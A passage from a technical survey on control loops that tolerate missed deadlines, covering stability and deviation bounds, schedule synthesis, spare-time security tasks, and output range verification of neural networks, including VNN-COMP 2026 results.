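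Another way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step. With missed deadlines, each state of the automaton can have its own function. In the toy loop under (1,2), let the measure equal the distance after a hit and 0.7 times the distance after a miss. If the distance is 1 after a hit, the measure is 1, and a miss changes the distance to 1.2 and the measure to 0.84. If the distance is 1 after a miss, the measure is 0.7, and a hit changes both to 0.5. The measure shrinks at every step, even though a miss increases the distance.

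### Measuring the deviation

Hobbs and colleagues measure how far missed deadlines can push the plant off course, instead of asking whether the loop is stable. They compute the trajectory the plant would follow without misses, then ask how far any permitted pattern of misses can take the plant from that trajectory within a fixed number of periods. The designer sets a limit on this deviation, such as the width of the free space on either side of a planned path.

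An exact answer requires following every pattern, and there can be up to 2¹⁵⁰ of them over 150 periods. The method that worked best follows all patterns for a short stretch, such as 16 periods, and then draws boxes around the states they reach. It uses a separate box for each number of misses just before the end of the stretch, because that number determines whether the next run may miss. The next stretch starts from these boxes. A 16-period stretch has at most 65,536 patterns to follow from each starting box. The boxes also contain states that no pattern reaches, so the result is an upper bound on the deviation.

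Approximations that need less computation often failed. One merges the hit and miss matrices into a single matrix whose entries are ranges. For a model racing car, it gave a bound on the deviation of up to 887 metres, although the limit was one centimetre. Drawing new boxes after every period also produced a bound that kept growing.

The car is an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale vehicle that starts 10 centimetres from a straight line. Its controller runs every 20 milliseconds and steers it along the line. With at most one miss in a row, the upper bound on the joint spectral radius was 0.944 and the bound on the deviation was 0.70 centimetres, within the limit. With at most two, the bounds were 0.959 and 1.69 centimetres, which is over the limit. The car was stable in both cases, but the method could prove it safe only in the first. Hobbs and colleagues stress that exceeding the limit with the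 bound does not prove that any run breaks it.

These bounds do not fit zero with kill, the policy the paper names for the example. Under that policy, if the car in the printed model is steering towards the line and misses every second deadline, starting with the first, it is 1.3 centimetres from the trajectory without misses after seven periods and 2.4 centimetres from it after fifteen. Both are well above the supposed maximum of 0.70. If the steering holds its last command instead, the same pattern gives at most 0.6 centimetres, so the published bounds were probably computed for hold. In the same model under hold, a repeated pattern of two misses and a hit takes the car 1.2 centimetres off after eight periods. This settles the open question about two misses, because it is an actual run that breaks the limit.

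Hobbs and colleagues also compared policies on four systems, with 100 starting states per system and at most two missed deadlines in a row. The table shows the number of starting states for which each policy gave the lowest bound, with ties counted for both policies.

| Policy | Electrical network | Steering motor | Aircraft pitch | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, kill | 91 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
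| Zero, kill | 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold or zero, skip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between policies varied widely from plant to plant. With up to three misses in a row, the bound for the aircraft was 82 under hold with kill and 162 under zero with kill, while for the electrical network it was 1.90 under all four policies. The ranking compares upper bounds, so a policy may rank badly only because its boxes grew faster. Unlike a Segway, none of the four plants is unstable by itself, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that skip may do better on plants that are.

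The calculation for the car with three misses under hold and kill took 26 minutes, and those for the other three policies ran past the one-hour limit. The guarantee also covers only the chosen horizon, and for the car a horizon of 150 periods is three seconds.

### An exact check with a logic solver

A limit on consecutive misses may allow patterns that the real scheduler would never produce. Yeolekar, Metta and colleagues, in *Checking Scheduling-induced Violations of Control Safety Properties*, avoid this by describing the plant and all the tasks on its processor in one set of logical formulas. The formulas contain the plant's state in each period and the release, start and end time of every run of every task. Starting states, release times and execution times may vary within given ranges. A solver searches for values that satisfy the formulas and make the plant leave its safe range.

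The method leaves out some scheduling rules at first to keep the formulas manageable. The solver may then propose a violation in which one task runs from 0 to 4 milliseconds and another runs from 3 to 5 on the same processor. This is impossible, so the method adds a rule that if the first task starts before the second, the second must wait for it to end. It adds similar rules when a proposed violation has a task running out of turn, the processor idling while a task is waiting, or the plant receiving a command that no run computed. The search ends with a real violation, including its starting state and schedule, or with a proof that none exists within the horizon.

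This method can prove that a loop is unsafe as well as safe, which the box method cannot. For the same type of model car, Yeolekar and colleagues found that only some patterns of misses, combined with particular starting states, lead to a collision. The method covers linear plants and a single processor core on which a task, once started, runs without interruption. It supports hold and zero, with late runs either aborted or allowed to continue. Like the deviation bounds, its proofs hold only up to a fixed horizon.

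### Guaranteeing stability and safety together

In *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis* (2025), Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues set out to guarantee both properties without a time limit. Their example is a motor whose speed must return from a disturbance within 0.3 seconds and stay within 0.08 of the course it would follow with no misses. It settles in time under (3,10). The patterns HHHMHHHMHM and HMMMHHHHHH both contain three misses in ten runs, but only the first also keeps the deviation within the limit. The second exceeds it because its three misses occur consecutively near the start.

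Their method first derives a constraint from the required settling time. In a cruise-control example, the speed must fall from 70 to 25 kilometres per hour within 100 periods, so they require the state to shrink to about 0.81 of its size every 20 periods. A formula from earlier work gives the share of deadlines the controller must meet as 75.3%, which they round up to 16 runs in 20. They use a simplified version of this constraint to choose one pattern for each controller, then check its deviation. They report a proof that checking up to the settling time is enough to guarantee safety for all time.

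The formula averages the growth rates given by the spectral radii of the hit and miss matrices, but these two numbers are not enough to establish stability. For the plant with the factor 0.8, any average of 0.99 and 0.8 is below 1, yet missing every third deadline makes the loop unstable. The formula needs a further condition, such as a single Lyapunov function that works for both matrices. A designer who repeats one fixed pattern of hits and misses can avoid the problem, because the spectral radius of the matrix product for that pattern determines its stability exactly. The guarantee then depends on the scheduler always producing that pattern.

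### Designing the controller for the misses

All these methods take the controller as given. Seidel and colleagues instead account for missed deadlines when designing it. They treat everything between two completed runs as one step, so the number of misses in that step determines which matrix applies. A graph shows which miss counts may follow one another under the constraint. The graph has 4 nodes and 10 edges for the constraint (3,5), and 36 nodes and 120 edges for (7,10).

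Each node has its own Lyapunov function, and each edge requires the function to shrink along it. A solver computes the functions and controller gains together, minimising γ, a bound on how strongly disturbances can affect the plant. The result is either one set of gains for all situations or a switching controller with a separate set for each node. In the (3,5) design for hold and kill, the switching controller reacts to the pendulum's angle more than twice as strongly after three misses as after a hit. If the solver finds no solution, a stabilising controller may still exist, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

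The framework covers skip as well as kill, which answers Seidel and colleagues' objection that most theory assumes kill. Existing methods for skip usually offer only probabilistic guarantees and may need heavy computation at run time. Maggio and colleagues add practical reasons against kill. Aborting a run may leave the controller's memory half updated, and the software must then undo the changes. If a run was late because of its input, the next run will start from a similar measurement and will probably be late too.

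Seidel and colleagues tested their controllers on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a base to keep a rod balanced upright, with a control period of 5 milliseconds. For each setting, they ran 100 experiments of about two minutes and caused a miss with probability 0.5 or 1 whenever the constraint allowed one. They compared their designs with the pendulum's original controller and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard optimal design, neither of which was built to account for misses. The table gives the average percentage of time, after the initial swing-up, that the rod stayed within about 11 degrees of upright.

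| Policy and constraint | Chance of a miss | Original | LQR | New, fixed gains | New, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, zero, (7,10) | 0.5 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Kill, zero, (7,10) | 1 | 96 | 18 | 95 | 97 |
| Kill, hold, (3,5) | 0.5 | 91 | 23 | 99 | 100 |
| Kill, hold, (3,5) | 1 | 82 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Skip, zero, (3,5) | 0.5 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| Skip, zero, (3,5) | 1 | 79 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
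| Skip, hold, (3,5) | 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 95 | 99 |
| Skip, hold, (3,5) | 1 | 13 | 13 | 99 | 99 |

The new designs clearly do better under hold, especially with skip, where the older controllers could hardly keep the rod up. Under zero, in every setting, at least one older controller kept it up about as long as the new design with fixed gains. With skip, zero and a miss probability of 0.5, both older controllers also moved the pendulum less than the new ones. The figures for the switching controller under skip and hold are the same in both settings for every measure in the paper, including the speeds, so one set may be a copying error.

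The experiment also shows that a proof of stability may guarantee little about safety. Under kill and hold, the analysis certified the original controller as stable, although its γ was 299 compared with 6.2 for the switching design. On the real pendulum, that controller let the rod lean more than 11 degrees for 9% to 18% of the time. Even the new designs sometimes failed under kill and zero. They kept the rod within 11 degrees for 95% to 97% of the time on average, but the standard deviations were 16 to 18 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for such averages, so the rod must have been down most of the time in a few of the 100 runs. The stability guarantee applies to a linear model of the pendulum near its upright position, and the real pendulum is nonlinear.

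## How can software and scheduling keep the misses within the bound?

A proof that a plant is safe under (1,3) is useful only if the controller never misses its deadline more than once in any three consecutive runs. Controllers usually share a processor with other tasks, so whether a run finishes in time depends on which other tasks are waiting. Schedulability analysis determines in advance whether a scheduler can keep every task within its constraint.

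### Matching the plant with the processor

In the three-layer design of Zhu and colleagues, the constraints that keep the plants safe have to match those that the tasks can meet on the available processors. If they don't, the designer changes the tasks' periods, priorities or allocation to processors and tries again.

A match doesn't require identical constraints. Suppose the scheduler guarantees at most a misses in any K runs, and the plant tolerates b misses in any Q runs. By a theorem of Bernat, Burns and Llamosí, converted here from hits to misses, the guarantee is sufficient exactly when

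b ≥ min(⌈Q/K⌉·a, Q − ⌊Q/K⌋·(K − a)),

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The first term holds because ⌈Q/K⌉ windows of K runs cover all Q runs, and each has at most a misses. The second holds because the Q runs contain ⌊Q/K⌋ complete windows, each with at least K − a hits. A scheduler that guarantees (1,3) is therefore good enough for a plant that needs (2,5), but not for one that needs (1,4).

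In *Quantitative Safety-Driven Co-Synthesis of Cyber-Physical System Implementations*, Hobbs, Xu and colleagues use this test to shorten the search. In their example, one controller needs up to 6 milliseconds in every 20, another needs 3 in every 10, and a third, non-control task needs 70 in every 130. Together they need 114% of the processor's time, so some deadlines must be missed. The third task tolerates (3,5). The first controller's plant may stray up to 5 units from the course it would follow without misses, and the computed bound on this deviation is 1.67 if one run in the window misses its deadline and 3.39 if two do. These bounds don't depend on the length of the window, so only (1,2) and (2,3) need further attention. For example, (1,2) permits every pattern that (1,6) permits and has the same deviation bound.

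The method then tries combinations of the two controllers' remaining constraints. It rejects a combination if the compulsory runs alone need more than 100% of the processor, and otherwise applies a full schedulability test. Finally, it drops any combination if another does at least as well for every plant. The designer receives a list of trade-offs in which a smaller deviation for one plant means a larger one for another.

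Wang and colleagues used a similar exchange for message delays between cars and an automated intersection. Their protocol prevents collisions however late the messages arrive, but it needs a known bound on the delay to guarantee that every car gets through. In traffic simulations, it clearly outperformed ordinary intersections as long as the maximum delay stayed within about 500 milliseconds, which gives the network's designers a target.

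### Counting the misses on one processor

*Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Three tasks with periods of 3, 5 and 6 milliseconds share a processor with a controller with a period of 10 milliseconds. Each has a worst-case execution time of 1 millisecond, the longest that any run takes when nothing interrupts it. Tasks with shorter periods have priority and can interrupt the others.

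The controller's response time R is the time from the start of its period until its run finishes, including any waiting. If C is the controller's own execution time, the worst case satisfies

R = C + ⌈R/3⌉ + ⌈R/5⌉ + ⌈R/6⌉,

because each rounded term counts how often one of the other tasks can get in the way. The solution comes from starting with R = C and putting each result back into the right-hand side until it stops changing. For C = 1, the values are 1, 4 and 5, so the controller always finishes within 5 milliseconds.

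Now suppose the designer wants to protect the controller from soft errors, which are brief faults such as those caused by radiation. The controller computes every command twice and compares the results, so C rises to 2 and R to 9, which still meets the deadline. If the results differ, the controller has to compute the command a third time, which raises C to 3 and R to 12, 2 milliseconds too late. A hard deadline therefore rules out this protection, even though the third computation is rarely needed.

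Typical worst-case analysis handles such cases by separating the typical load, under which every run is on time, from occasional overloads. It multiplies the number of deadlines one overload can make a task miss by the number of overloads that can affect K consecutive runs. In the example, the late run finishes at 12 milliseconds and the next one at 18, before its deadline at 20, so one error causes one miss. An error can affect any of ten consecutive runs if it occurs within a stretch of 120 milliseconds. This is the sum of the 90 milliseconds between the start of the first period and the start of the tenth, 18 for the longest time the processor can stay busy with these tasks, and 12 for the longest response. If errors are at least E milliseconds apart, the controller misses at most ⌈120/E⌉ deadlines in ten runs.

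Liang and colleagues suppose that the controller tolerates (2,10) and conclude that the protected system is schedulable. By this formula, staying within that bound requires errors to be at least 60 milliseconds apart. The paper generally assumes only that there is at most one error in every 30 milliseconds, the interval after which the tasks' starting times repeat. Errors 30 milliseconds apart could make the first, fourth, seventh and tenth runs late, which is four misses in ten. Soft errors are normally much rarer, but they are random, so no minimum time between them is guaranteed.

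### Priorities that depend on recent misses

With ordinary fixed priorities, a low-priority task can miss many deadlines in a row while a higher-priority task meets deadlines it could miss without exceeding its bound. Choi, Kim and Zhu proposed job-class-level scheduling in 2019 to correct this. It sorts each task's runs into classes by how many deadlines in a row the task has just met, and gives each class its own priority. A task's priority rises after misses and falls as it meets more deadlines in a row.

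Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scheduler with two tasks. Task A needs 6 milliseconds in every 10 and tolerates (2,4), and task B needs 4 in every 7 and tolerates (4,7). Together they need 117% of the processor's time. The scheduler gives a task that missed its last deadline priority over one that met its last deadline. If both tasks have just missed, B goes first because its deadline is shorter.

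The analysis starts with the response time of each class. After a miss, B has the highest priority and finishes in 4 milliseconds. After a miss, A can be delayed only by a run of B that also follows a miss. That run always meets its deadline, so the next run of B that follows a miss can start no sooner than 14 milliseconds later. A therefore waits at most 4 milliseconds and finishes within 10 milliseconds, which is its deadline. The calculation assumes the system aborts late runs so that they don't delay later ones.

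The next step is to build a tree of possible patterns, in which a run can hit or miss after a hit but can only hit after a miss. The worst path alternates between misses and hits, giving A two misses in four runs and B four in seven, so both tasks stay within their constraints even though the processor cannot complete all their work.

According to Zhu and colleagues, this scheduler achieves up to 56% higher schedulability than earlier ones on a single processor, meaning it can guarantee the constraints of more task sets. They don't state the processor load or constraints behind this figure, or whether it is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. It is also the largest gain they observed, so it is a poor guide to the typical one. They report that the scheduler's analysis runs much faster than the analysis for conventional fixed priorities, so a machine could use it during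 operation to decide whether to accept a new task.

Hobbs and colleagues tried the scheduler on five car-related controllers with periods from 10 to 100 milliseconds, which together needed 132% of a processor. Of 19,200 combinations of constraints, 2,439 were schedulable, and all but seven of these were inferior to another schedulable combination. In all seven, the suspension and cruise controllers met every deadline, and the misses occurred in the other three controllers. When all five had the same period, the schedulability test accepted no combination, because it then requires the total load to be at most 100%.

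### Building the schedule in advance

A different approach, suited to controllers with equal periods, fixes the schedule before the machine starts. In *Safety-Aware Flexible Schedule Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems using Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Xu, Ghosh and colleagues consider five controllers with a period of 20 milliseconds on a processor that can run only two of them per period. They first bound each plant's deviation under many constraints and keep the safe ones. For each controller, they then build an automaton that accepts any pattern of hits and misses satisfying at least one of that controller's safe constraints.

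A larger automaton tracks all five controllers together and allows at most two hits in each period. Every path it accepts is a schedule that keeps all five plants safe, and a path that returns to an earlier state can repeat forever. The search either finds such a schedule or shows that none exists for these constraints. Some familiar scheduling rules lose their guarantees in this setting. For example, least laxity first, which always runs the task with the least time to spare, can fail even when a safe schedule exists.

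Hobbs and colleagues used this scheduler for their five controllers, which had equal periods and together needed 170% of the processor's time. They found 133 combinations of constraints that were not inferior to any other. The limit of two runs per period wastes some processor time, because the three shortest tasks together need only 14 of the 20 milliseconds and could all run in the same period.

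Finding the safe constraints takes most of the computing time. In *Statistical Approach to Efficient and Deterministic Schedule Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Ghosh and colleagues replace this step with random sampling. They use a few random patterns to estimate a bound on the deviation, test it on a larger sample, and raise it whenever a sampled pattern exceeds it. For a model car under the (2,3) constraint over five periods, the first two patterns gave a bound of 0.048. The larger sample contained a pattern with a deviation of 0.316, so the bound was raised to that value, which passed the next test.

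A bound that passes is supposed to hold for at least 99% of random patterns, so the worst pattern may still exceed it. The method therefore ends with an exact check. The finished schedule fixes one pattern for each controller, so a computer can calculate each trajectory and compare it with the safety margin.

When the constraints come from the deterministic analysis, every permitted pattern is safe over the period analysed, so the scheduler may depart from its plan as long as it respects the constraints. The statistical version's guarantee covers only the exact schedule it checked. In the published test, that guarantee applies to one starting state per plant and 100 periods (two seconds).

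The statistical version took 13.5 seconds in that test. The deterministic version follows all patterns for a short stretch before simplifying. With stretches of 15 periods, it took 12 minutes and found no schedule; with stretches of 18, it took 89 minutes and found one. Sampling therefore saved time in this test but wasn't necessary for finding a schedule.

In the final check, the motor's exact deviation appears as 0.157, above its margin of 0.1, although the paper states that all five plants stay within their margins. The constraint listed for the motor is (1,2), for which both versions give a deviation of at most 0.0546. The 0.157 may be a misprint, but it also equals the paper's estimate for (3,5), which is unsafe for this motor.

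### What the spare time can buy

In 2019, Liang and colleagues allowed control tasks to miss some deadlines and used the freed time to add tasks that monitor a car's electronics for attacks. As Zhu and colleagues describe the study, the method first determines which misses the control loops can tolerate while staying stable, then chooses a processor, a priority and a period for each monitoring task. More frequent monitoring improves security but makes the controllers miss more deadlines, which slows the plants' recovery from disturbances. Zhu and colleagues give no figures for this trade-off. The stability test uses the pattern of misses over one full cycle of the tasks, so its result depends on that pattern repeating.

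The 2020 study by Liang and colleagues applied the same idea to soft errors, using two kinds of protection. One computes everything twice, as in the example above, and is assumed to detect every error. The other adds built-in checks, such as a timer that detects when a program hangs, and is assumed to detect 70% of errors. Error coverage is the probability that an error is either detected or harmless because it occurs while the processor is idle. In the four-task example, the processor is idle 20% of the time, so coverage is 0.2 without any protection. Computing the controller's commands twice raises it only to 0.3, because the other three tasks remain unprotected.

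The main test used 50 artificial sets of eight tasks, four of them controllers, on one processor. When the tasks needed less than 40% of the processor, hard and weakly-hard deadlines both allowed full coverage. At 90%, neither allowed meaningful protection. Between these loads, weakly-hard deadlines allowed more coverage than hard ones, up to about 0.7 at 70% load and about 0.5 at 80%. These results come from simulated schedules, not from the bound on misses described above. The researchers also chose the constraints of the four non-control tasks at random, so part of the gain comes from a tolerance that real tasks may not have.

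A second test took nine tasks from a prototype driver-assistance system and added four controllers. The original tasks were too slow to be schedulable, so the researchers shortened the execution times. At half the original times, coverage reached 0.46 on four processors and 0.76 on five. On four processors, coverage started at 0.27, mainly because of idle time. The study doesn't report what hard deadlines would have achieved with these tasks.

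*REPOSE* uses the spare time only when a detector reports a possible attack. The scheduler can then clear the memory that the suspect task used, restart the task, or do both. Before acting, it checks whether the extra work would make any task late. If so, it counts that task's recent misses and goes ahead only if the constraint allows one more. Under (2,20), a task that has missed one deadline in its last twenty runs can miss another, but two misses already reach the limit. If no action is possible, the scheduler alerts an administrator and lets the tasks continue.

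The evaluation used 5,000 artificial sets of ten tasks and assumed that clearing the memory takes 20% of a task's execution time. The reported "price of security" reflects how often the tasks cannot absorb the extra work. At a processor load of 80%, it was 29% with hard deadlines and 0.06% with weakly-hard ones. The paper doesn't state which weakly-hard constraint produced the lower figure, and the choice matters a lot. If tasks miss 5% of their deadlines at random, about 26% of twenty-run histories contain at least two misses, which leaves no room under (2,20), but only about 0.3% contain five or more.

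These task sets had no plants attached, so the figures measure how often the scheduler would permit a security action, not whether a machine would stay safe. A separate simulation did include a plant, two masses joined by springs. After an attack corrupted the controller's input, clearing the memory and restarting the task brought the masses back to their intended course, while clearing the memory alone left them in an unsafe state. The simulation did not vary the number of permitted misses.

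### The bound is only as good as the execution times

All these guarantees depend on knowing how long each task can take. If an ordinary run of the protected controller in the four-task example takes 3 milliseconds instead of the estimated 2, the controller misses two of every three deadlines even without a soft error, and the proof of (2,10) no longer applies.

Caches and pipelines make these times hard to bound, and on multicore processors a task's speed can also depend on how heavily the other cores use shared memory. Liang and colleagues leave communication between processors out of their model, and the schedule-synthesis studies consider only one processor. Hobbs and colleagues report that engineers in industry mostly measure execution times instead of deriving bounds from the code. Deadlines are then missed, and engineers compensate by testing and adjusting the controllers through trial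 and error.

A designer can keep a very cautious bound on execution time and use weakly-hard constraints to make it less restrictive. If the scheduler attempts every run, most runs still finish because they need less time than the bound, and the (m,K) guarantee holds even when many do not. Pessimistic estimates are therefore practical, but they still have to be true upper bounds.

Probabilistic methods lack that certainty. In *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) start with the ranges engineers consider plausible for each task's worst-case execution time. A search program looks for combinations of execution times and task arrivals that break the weakly-hard constraints in a simulator of a commercial scheduler. A statistical model then estimates the probability of a violation for any combination of execution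 times and identifies the combinations for which it is acceptably low. The researchers tested the method on a satellite system and on artificial systems, where an analysis took at most 22.1 hours.

Engineers can use the result to set a limit on execution time before they write the code, but not to predict how long the finished code will take. Unlike most of the literature, Lee and colleagues use (m,K) to limit consecutive misses within a window and don't count isolated ones, so their result cannot directly support a safety proof that assumes a limit on total misses.

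Run-time enforcement doesn't rely on estimates in the same way. The commercial scheduler in that study, part of BlackBerry's QNX operating system, can divide tasks into groups with their own time budgets and interrupt a task when its group's budget runs out. This stops one slow task from taking time that others need. However, the interrupted task may miss its deadline, so the designer still needs a limit on how often it exceeds its budget. A scheduler that counts misses, as in REPOSE, can refuse optional work when a task has no allowed misses left, but it cannot make a slow computation finish on time.

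## What can be proved about a neural network's output over a set of inputs?

A command that arrives on schedule can still be a bad one. If a neural network computes the commands, the designer needs to know which ones it can produce when its measurements are slightly wrong. Suppose each sensor has an error of at most 0.1. The possible measurements then form a box, with one interval per sensor. Output range analysis computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs over this box and checks it for dangerous commands.

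A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one in this field is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Tests combined with a Lipschitz constant can cover a whole box, but the number of tests becomes impractical as the network's inputs increase. With points 0.1 apart between −1 and 1, a network with one input needs 21 tests, one with five inputs needs about 4 million, and one with ten needs about 17 trillion.

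A targeted search can also miss every counterexample, meaning an input in the box whose output violates the property being checked. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 properties. Its designers hid counterexamples in some of them. The best verifier found 45 counterexamples, while a simple baseline tool that follows the network's gradient towards worse outputs found none.

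### Interval arithmetic

The fastest method passes the whole box through the network, layer by layer, and records the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. As an illustration, take the network

u = −0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x), for x in [−0.8, 0.8].

The example network has two neurons, and its output always equals −0.8x. Both ReLU terms lie in [0, 0.8], so interval arithmetic gives a command u in [−0.64, 0.64]. This range is exact, but it doesn't show which command goes with which x. It allows a command of 0.64 at x = 0.8, where the actual command is −0.64. The same loss of information made the crude reachable set for the toy loop too wide to prove safety.

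In other networks, even the computed range is too wide. The expression ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals 1 for every x in [0, 0.8]. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 0.8] from [1, 1.8] and gets [0.2, 1.8], because it lets x take different values in the two terms. Cutting the input range in half gives [0.6, 1.4] for each half, which halves the error. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that repeated cutting reaches any desired precision in a finite number of steps. However, halving the range of each of ten inputs just once splits the input set into 1,024 boxes.

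### Linear relaxation

A more precise method encloses each activation between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z lies in [a, b], with a below zero and b above it, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b·(z − a)/(b − a),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z cannot be negative, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if z cannot be positive, it is 0. Only neurons whose sum can have either sign therefore introduce an error.

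In the two-neuron network, both sums lie in [−0.8, 0.8], so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.4. With α = 0.5, the lower line is 0.5z. The largest possible command combines the lower line for the first neuron, whose weight is negative, with the upper line for the second:

u ≤ −0.8·(0.5x) + 0.8·(−0.5x + 0.4) = −0.8x + 0.32.

The same method gives the smallest possible command, −0.8x − 0.32, so the command is always within 0.32 of −0.8x. At x = 0.8 it lies between −0.96 and −0.32, which proves that it pushes towards the target.

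These lines give a total range of [−0.96, 0.96], wider than the range from interval arithmetic. With α = 0, the bounds become −0.4x ± 0.32. The total range is exact again, but the bounds follow the true command less closely. The best slope therefore depends on whether the proof relies on the total range or on how the command varies with x.

The CROWN family of verifiers applies this idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. To find a lower bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sum from the layer before and repeats until only the inputs remain. This gives a single linear expression, and setting each input to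 one end of its interval gives the expression's minimum over the box.

Each pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The verifier also needs the interval [a, b] for every neuron, which it can get by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to tighten the result. The method also works for other functions that can be enclosed between lines, including sine, the hyperbolic tangent and products of two variables.

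Linear relaxation tracks how neurons depend on the same input, so in the earlier example it gives exactly 1 for ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a symbolic version of linear relaxation tightened the output ranges of networks that recognise handwritten digits "by at least 100%" compared with plain intervals. This presumably means the plain intervals were at least twice as wide.

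### Exact encoding and case splitting

An exact method has to decide whether each ReLU is on, and passes its sum through, or off, and outputs zero. A mixed-integer linear program can express this choice. It consists of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. For a neuron with sum z in [a, b] and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b·d and y ≤ z − a·(1 − d),

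where d is either 0 or 1. If d is 1, they force y to equal z, and if d is 0, they force y to be 0. A solver then finds the largest and smallest output of the whole network. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the best known algorithms for such programs take exponential time in the worst case, whereas linear programs without whole-number variables can be solved efficiently.

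Allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact encoding into a linear program. Each ReLU's graph then lies in a triangle bounded by y = 0, y = z and the upper line from the previous method. Using both lower lines is more precise than using only one. In the two-neuron network, the bounds on the command are off by 0.32 at x = 0 but exact at x = 0.8 and x = −0.8.

Another way to get an exact result is to split the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 0.8, the first neuron is on and the second is off. If x is between −0.8 and 0, the first is off and the second is on. In both cases u = −0.8x, so splitting the input at zero removes the whole error of 0.32.

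The α,β-CROWN verifier combines splitting with linear relaxation in a procedure called branch and bound. As Li and colleagues describe it, the verifier usually searches for a counterexample first, then tries to prove the property with a single relaxation pass. If neither succeeds, it cuts the box in two, discards any piece for which the bounds prove the property, and keeps cutting the rest. One rule for choosing which input to split multiplies the width of each input's interval by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound and picks the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

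Li and colleagues argue that mixed-integer and logic solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. They develop a competing tool, α,β-CROWN, but the 2026 competition results support their point, since the best tools all used linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

### Refining a few layers at a time

The exact encoding of a deep network needs an integer variable for every neuron that could be either on or off, so the program soon becomes too large to solve. *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) keeps the program small enough to solve by encoding only a few layers at a time.

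Their method first computes an interval for every neuron, then tightens these intervals with linear programs. It next adds integer variables for selected neurons, layer by layer, to tighten the intervals further. To bound a neuron in layer l, it encodes only the layers from l − s to l, where s is the length of the window, and represents earlier layers only by the intervals already computed. In a network with ten layers of 50 neurons, a window with s = 2 contains at most 150 neurons that need integer variables, instead of 500.

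Leaving out earlier constraints can only make the computed range larger, so the result still contains every possible output. But the method loses any dependency between neurons that arises before the window. A longer window recovers more of these dependencies but makes the program larger. The method also handles smooth activation functions by enclosing them in polygons. More segments give a closer fit but require more integer variables. Huang and colleagues report significantly tighter output ranges than the leading method they compared it with.

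### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can turn some input from a given set into an output in a forbidden set, when linear constraints describe both sets. Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof. Schilling and Zimmermann, who recount these results in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide the question in general once the network acts repeatedly in a feedback loop.

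NP-completeness means no known algorithm is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, and an exact verifier may have to examine a large share of them. A practical verifier therefore either gives a loose bound or risks running out of time.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. A verifier's result that no counterexample exists generally has no such short check, so users have to trust the verifier's code unless it also produces a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

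One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, encodes logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. For example, ReLU(1 − p − q − r) is 1 if p, q and r are all 0, and 0 if at least one of them is 1. A network built from such neurons can check whether an input solves the puzzle, so a verifier that covers all inputs has to determine whether a solution exists. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many particular networks are much easier to verify.

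### What current verifiers achieve

In July 2026, the competition compared 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks for the previous year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

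The table shows the winner's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | Control of a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
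| MetaRoom | Indoor object recognition | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Certified training | Image classification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | Road sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

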